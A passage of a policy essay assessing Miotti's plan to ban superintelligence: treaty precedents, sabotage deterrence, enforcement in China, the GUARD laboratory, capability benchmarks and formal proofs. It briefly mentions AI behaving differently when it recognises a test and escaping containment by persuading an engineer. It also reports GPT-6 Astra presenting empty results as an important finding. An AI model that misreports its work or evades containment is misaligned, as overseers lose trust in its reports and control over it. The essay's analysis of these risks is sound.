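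The nuclear precedent is the strongest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear powers down. But it let five countries keep their weapons, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal and then tested a bomb. Nuclear control counts as a success if nine countries have weapons instead of thirty, but on Miotti's view a single uncontrolled superintelligence would be a complete failure. The countries he most needs to restrain also include two that the treaty allowed to keep nuclear weapons.

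The Biological Weapons Convention is more of a warning, because it has no inspection system and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. Miotti acknowledges that there have been defections but replies that countries have rarely used such weapons. His reply is less reassuring for superintelligence, because he thinks that building it would itself be a disaster.

Human cloning is an even weaker precedent. Many countries banned it quickly, but no binding worldwide treaty exists and the United States has never passed a federal ban. Miotti says cloning would have been economically and militarily valuable, but it is hard to see how a cloned baby would have given any government a quick advantage over its rivals, whereas advanced AI plainly could.

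States also have an option between agreement and war. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that rival states can restrain each other by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, others could disrupt its training runs with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, bomb its data centres. This requires no treaty and little trust, which is an advantage when no treaty is in sight.

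But a country can sabotage only the projects it finds in time, so short breakout times and scattered training make deterrence harder too. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres might also start the war that Miotti fears. Sabotage looks more useful as a last resort to back up an agreement, which is roughly how the draft treaty treats it. Members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and could disrupt a dangerous project if those failed.

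### China and the veto

A Narrow Path calls for national regulators that are independent of politics and have the power to close projects or dissolve companies. A critic on LessWrong, writing for a 2025 exercise run by the AI safety research group Apart Research, doubts that China's political system would allow this. Under pressure from the state and industry, the critic argues, a regulator might overlook a small breach, then a larger one, and end up protecting the company it should be policing.

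Local officials could also undermine the ban, because their careers depend on growth and prestige. During China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. Officials might do the same for a successful local AI company. The company might train several models below the threshold on grey-market chips, then merge them into a much more capable one. And once China could make enough advanced chips itself, its leaders would have less to lose by abandoning the treaty.

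The critic draws remedies mainly from China's civil nuclear industry, where IAEA inspectors work alongside regulators from Party-led ministries. The critic would have the treaty require competence and openness, which outsiders can check, instead of independence. International staff could watch local officials while supplying them with equipment and training, and the Party's committees inside companies could help enforce the rules. To keep China from leaving, the critic would combine sanctions with access to chips, prestigious roles in joint projects and an early promise to share AI's benefits.

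These changes are sensible, but the pollution case suggests that enforcement depends on the central government, since local cheating declined only when Beijing sent its own inspectors. Better regulators will hardly help unless China's leaders want a ban, and if they do, they have powerful ways to impose it. The critic adds that the United States may currently be the bigger obstacle to an agreement.

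Both countries could protect themselves through the plan's Executive Board, where major states would be "permanent members with vetoes" on its decisions. Wood (2024) reports in *The Narrow Path* that an audience member at a webinar with Miotti objected that vetoes would make it impossible to secure wide compliance, as they had wrecked the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy. Robert Whitfield, who chairs the trustees of One World Trust, replied that countries would agree much faster if they could keep their vetoes. He suggested a quick treaty to secure Phase 0, followed by a stronger one, closer to Baruch's, for the long term.

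Whitfield is probably right about speed. The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto over punishing violators, and the Soviet Union refused to accept that. But countries with a veto would have little reason to give it up in a second treaty, and in the meantime the United States or China could block any action against itself. The draft treaty has much the same problem, since an Executive Council that initially contains only those two countries would govern it. The treaty does support each country's own intelligence gathering, so each could still monitor the other if the council deadlocked.

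### National laws first

ControlAI's Direct Institutional Plan (DIP) now asks lawmakers to ban superintelligence in their own countries first, with an international agreement to follow. ControlAI's *Designing the DIP* argues that a good plan should tackle the whole problem, be open about its aims, make use of extra help as it arrives and strengthen democratic institutions.

This order lets lawmakers act without waiting for the United States and China, and a country that already licenses its developers gives international inspectors something to check. But the countries that act first may not be the ones that matter most. The draft treaty comes with an estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch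 up. A British ban would cover Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but Google could move their work abroad.

By late 2026, ControlAI's campaign had led to many meetings and a British bill that lacked government backing. The kill-switch bill in Congress would let the US government stop particular models but would not ban superintelligence. Neither the United States nor China has adopted the ban. A verified slowdown between the two countries was still only a recommendation when Axios reported on the AI Futures Project's proposals in July 2026.

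The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would work toward such an agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, as earlier arms control did. ControlAI asks for the ban from the start. Its demand is easier for voters to understand, but the staged approach seems more likely to get two governments that don't yet want a ban to join.

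## What would be built instead: a science of intelligence and AI under human control

Countries that gave up superintelligence would share in powerful AI that they develop together and keep under human control. The most advanced work would happen at GUARD, the Global Unit for AI Research and Development. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti compares this international laboratory to CERN, the European physics centre. Companies could keep working within the limits of their licences, but GUARD could go further, under security fit for military secrets. Miotti also wants GUARD to give governments an outlet for their ambitions, so that none races ahead alone and develops superintelligence, by accident or on purpose.

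### A shared laboratory

A year before the plan, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) had already proposed a laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The laboratory would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, look for provably safe designs that matched them, and only then slowly make those designs more capable. If it couldn't prove a design safe, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. It would first produce narrow scientific tools, and later general systems that could automate much of the economy.

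The MAGIC paper acknowledges that a single secret laboratory might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups, so it suggests a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise. It also proposes that MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. A method for improving small models might be safe in itself, but someone could apply it to the largest models and make them far more capable.

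Whoever ran such a laboratory would control the strongest AI in the world. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends a team that estimates the risk of catastrophe at each stage and is separate from the people managing that risk. It also recommends detailed plans for responding to model theft and to attempts to seize power from within. GUARD would need both the team and the plans, and Miotti says little about who would oversee its staff. One LessWrong reader of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD could sell shares and access to its models, which might win over the industry. That would raise money, but it would also give GUARD investors and customers who wanted quick releases, and Miotti wants to free AI development from that pressure.

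Docker asks what the agreement would offer a country like Nigeria, which might expect its economy to grow faster outside it. Miotti answers that Nigeria is as exposed to extinction as anyone else and would receive GUARD's results once they were proven safe. Docker then points out that the most useful results could also be the most dangerous, and asks whether Nigeria would really get them. Miotti accepts the problem. An AI that did for most of chemistry and biology what AlphaFold does for proteins could help someone design a new pathogen, even if people had the AI fully under control. GUARD might therefore give some results only to member governments.

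This is honest, but it doesn't reassure Nigeria. The more powerful a result is, the stronger GUARD's reasons for withholding it, and Miotti doesn't say who would decide or how a small country could object. The MAGIC paper has the beginnings of a better answer, which is to share what the AI discovers. The formula for a new drug costs almost nothing to pass on, and it's much harder to misuse than the AI that found it. But to automate its offices, Nigeria would need to use GUARD's systems, probably over the internet, and GUARD could cut off its access.

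Nigeria has little chance of building leading AI models itself, so outside the agreement it would probably depend on foreign companies that could also cut it off. Even modest benefits might persuade it to join, but they are less likely to persuade the United States or China, which could build the technology without GUARD.

### A thermometer for intelligence

Phase 2 of the plan begins with a science of intelligence, because GUARD would need to know how close its systems were to superintelligence, and nobody can measure that yet.

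Docker asks why scaling laws aren't enough. Miotti calls them helpful observations without a theory behind them. A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of past training runs. In a simple version, a model's error at predicting text is proportional to C⁻ᵇ, where C is the training compute and b is a small constant. If b is 0.05, ten times as much compute lowers the error by about 11%. Such formulas have worked well across a huge range of model sizes, so developers can use them to predict that the next model will be better. But no formula predicts which abilities, such as writing malware or persuading voters, will come with an 11% drop in error.

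Miotti compares the study of intelligence today to the study of heat before thermometers. People began by putting one hand in cold water and the other in hot and noting the difference, and they gradually developed reliable scales and then a theory. Miotti thinks intelligence, which he defines as the ability to accomplish goals, is a physical phenomenon that scientists can measure in the same way. Once they had a scale, they could find the level at which AI becomes able to overpower people, subtract a safety margin, and stop AI development there.

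One weakness of the analogy is that two good tests often disagree about which of two AIs is more capable, while two good thermometers agree about which of two objects is hotter. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of Epoch AI's capabilities index, but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. Intelligence may be many abilities that usually rise together. Regulators would then need separate limits for AI research, hacking, biology and so on, and a model could be well below most of them and still be dangerous. Another weakness is that an AI that recognises a test can behave differently during it.

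A safety margin also has to be wider than the jump a model might make between one test and the next. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI handled over 6,000 text-based tasks. They found little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks. AI mostly improved continuously and broadly across tasks, so repeated measurements could give some warning. But the tasks came from ordinary work, and smooth progress can still be very fast, especially if AI speeds up AI research.

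### Comparing AI with people at work

Miotti wants to start measuring AI before there is a theory of intelligence. He complains that developers train their models to beat crude tests and that the scores mostly rank AIs against each other. A lawmaker who learns that Claude is two points ahead of ChatGPT still doesn't know whether Claude can do a salesperson's job. He wants "grounded" benchmarks, which give people and AIs the same real work. Under the licensing system, regulators would use one of these benchmarks to compare AIs with remote workers. They would treat an AI that outperformed the workers as though it had crossed a compute threshold, however little compute its developer had used.

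A year later, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) published something close to this in *Remote Labor Index*. They bought samples of finished work from freelancers and assembled 240 projects, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the client's brief, the necessary files and a professional's finished version. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. Human judges compared the AI's version with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it. They judged the best AI's work acceptable on 2.5% of projects.

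The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. Some of this improvement came from a better set-up, in which a second AI criticised the work and the first revised it. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the best score today is probably higher.

The researchers also tried replacing the human judges with an AI. It ranked the models correctly but accepted the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, while people had accepted only 6.3%. So the AI judge could compare AIs with each other but not with people, which is the comparison Miotti cares about. For now, a regulator who wanted to use the remote-worker test would have to pay people to mark it.

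Even a perfect score wouldn't mean AI could replace remote workers. The index leaves out projects that involve talking to people or waiting to see results. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, unlike most jobs.

Epoch AI came closer to testing AI on a real job by using its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, and that a human employee would have had to redo or correct every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty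 results as an important finding about those models. The researchers had already dropped one task, making basic charts, because AI could usually do it on the first attempt.

Epoch repeated the trial in November with six newer models. None met its standard for employees, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. Even the two at the top of Epoch's general index fell short. This supports Miotti's case for grounded tests, since a high rank on the index didn't mean a model could do a person's job. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, is more impressed. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual work on a computer, though he too finds important gaps.

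On these results, AI hasn't yet outperformed remote workers in general, so Miotti's alarm would probably not have gone off. That is a problem for his test, because AI already writes most of the code at the leading AI companies. He reasons that an AI as competent as a person could do AI research, as people do, and would quickly build something stronger. But an AI could become able to do that research while it was still bad at designing jewellery or animating advertisements, and an average over all remote work would then give the warning too late. A better alarm would test AI research directly, as some of Epoch's tasks do.

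### Can most work be automated below the danger line?

The remote-worker test also exposes a tension in the plan. Miotti expects machines to take over most labour during the ban, and he cites this to show how little people would give up. But he also says an AI as generally capable as a human puts us "in the danger territory". It is hard to see how AI could do most people's jobs without coming close to that level of capability.

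One option is to build narrow tools. A thousand of them might do a thousand jobs without any being able to do AI research. However, the systems automating office work today are mostly general. General models hold the record scores on the Remote Labor Index, and OpenAI advertises *GPT-6 Astra* as one model that can code, fill in online forms and update customer records. Building a separate tool for each job would take much longer and cost more.

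Miotti's test leads to a licence, not necessarily a ban, so regulators could also allow general systems that outperform remote workers. But companies would then be running large numbers of systems that he thinks could soon produce superintelligence. GUARD could run them more safely, but it would then be managing a large part of the world economy from a secure laboratory.

Physical work is a further obstacle. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do about three-quarters of physical tasks in the United States, mostly in limited settings, but that they compete with people on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. AI might well speed this up, but these estimates still make Miotti's forecast for a world without superintelligence look optimistic. A strictly enforced ban would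 probably sacrifice much more growth than he suggests. That could still be worthwhile if the danger is as great as he believes, but he should acknowledge the trade-off.

### Steam engines and hydrogen bombs

Docker doubts that the science can come first, because engineers built steam engines long before anyone had a good theory of heat and improved them by seeing what went wrong. Miotti agrees that companies can build AI without a theory, since they are doing so now. But he says they can't make it safe by trial and error, because nobody would be left to learn from an extinction the way people learn from a factory explosion or a plane crash.

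I would put the reply slightly differently.

Trial and error remains useful as long as people can survive every error, so researchers can experiment on weaker systems and stop before the stronger ones. Miotti says much the same when he calls testing versus theory a false choice. But experiments on weaker systems may not show how a much stronger one would behave.

Miotti contrasts superintelligence with nuclear physics. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They had a theory that let them calculate that it almost certainly wouldn't. No one can do a similar calculation for superintelligence.

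Miotti adds that some bombs had a blast radius "multiple orders of magnitude" larger than their makers expected and nearly killed the pilot. He doesn't name a test, but the unexpectedly large blast was probably Castle Bravo, the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, would contribute almost nothing to the reaction. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. But the yield was only 2.5 times the prediction, and since blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, the radius was only about 36% larger, far less than Miotti claims. His remark about the pilot may refer to the Soviet Tsar Bomba test of 1961, but that bomb's yield was close to what its designers intended.

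Even the corrected story is worrying, and it counts partly against Miotti's plan. The designers of Castle Bravo had a far better theory of their bomb than anyone has of intelligence, yet one wrong assumption made their forecast badly wrong. A mature science of intelligence could contain a similar mistake. The safety margin below superintelligence would have to allow for errors in the theory as well as in the measurements, and nobody could test by experiment whether it was wide enough.

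### Proving that an AI is safe

Miotti's most ambitious hope is that developers will write a formal specification, an exact statement of what a system must and must not do, and then prove mathematically that the system always meets it. Such a proof would cover every case its assumptions allow, not just the cases someone tests.

Engineers already do this for some critical software. Miotti mentions military helicopters, probably meaning an American project that protected an unmanned helicopter with seL4, a small operating-system core. Researchers had proved that seL4 meets its specification, using about 200,000 lines of proof for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. Modern AI models have billions of parameters that no one wrote by hand, so proving something useful about one directly would be far harder.

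ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, set out to extend these methods in its Safeguarded AI programme. The approach is to build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as a power grid, and specify what must never happen there. An AI then proposes what to do, along with a proof that its proposal is safe according to the model. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) described plans for some academic groups to publish openly and for joint research with other countries. This culture is very different from MAGIC's and probably better for finding mistakes in a specification.

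Proofs have become much easier to produce since the interview. Miotti's example in 2024 was AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes mathematical proofs a computer can check. He hoped that narrow systems like this could do the work without anyone building more general AI. By 2026, AI was proving open problems in mathematics, but general models were doing much of it. GPT-6 Astra, which set the mathematics record that Lee reports, also fills in forms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that Anthropic's general model solved two open problems in theoretical physics. The best tools for Miotti's safety research may therefore be models that his rules would restrict.

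This matters less than it might, because a small, trusted program can check every step of a proof, even one produced by a dangerous AI. But the program can't check whether the specification matches what people meant. A rule like "the camera software can never change the flight controls" is easy enough to state formally, while "never help anyone to make a biological weapon" isn't, because it depends on facts about biology and about what people will do with an answer.

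Miotti partly accepts this when he suggests proving only some core components, under assumptions such as limited compute and no internet access. That seems achievable, and it would make containment much stronger. But the proof wouldn't cover what the AI tells people, and an AI that can't reach the internet can still persuade an engineer to connect it.

### What would remain unsolved

Even if the plan succeeded, whoever controlled transformative AI could automate huge amounts of labour and gain enormous economic and military power. People would still have to decide how to distribute the wealth and which decisions to reserve for humans. Miotti would keep political leaders human, but he wants democracies to settle such questions for themselves.

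Miotti also doubts that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could please everyone. Some people want others to suffer, and only one person can be the best at something. A society with vast wealth would still have to choose between settling other planets and making everyone on Earth richer. More intelligence can't remove these conflicts, so he thinks people will always need to compromise.

He is surely right about that, but some of the compromises can't wait until Phase 2. GUARD is his answer to concentrated power, but it would concentrate power too unless its members agreed early about who would control it. Nigeria would also want to know its share before signing.
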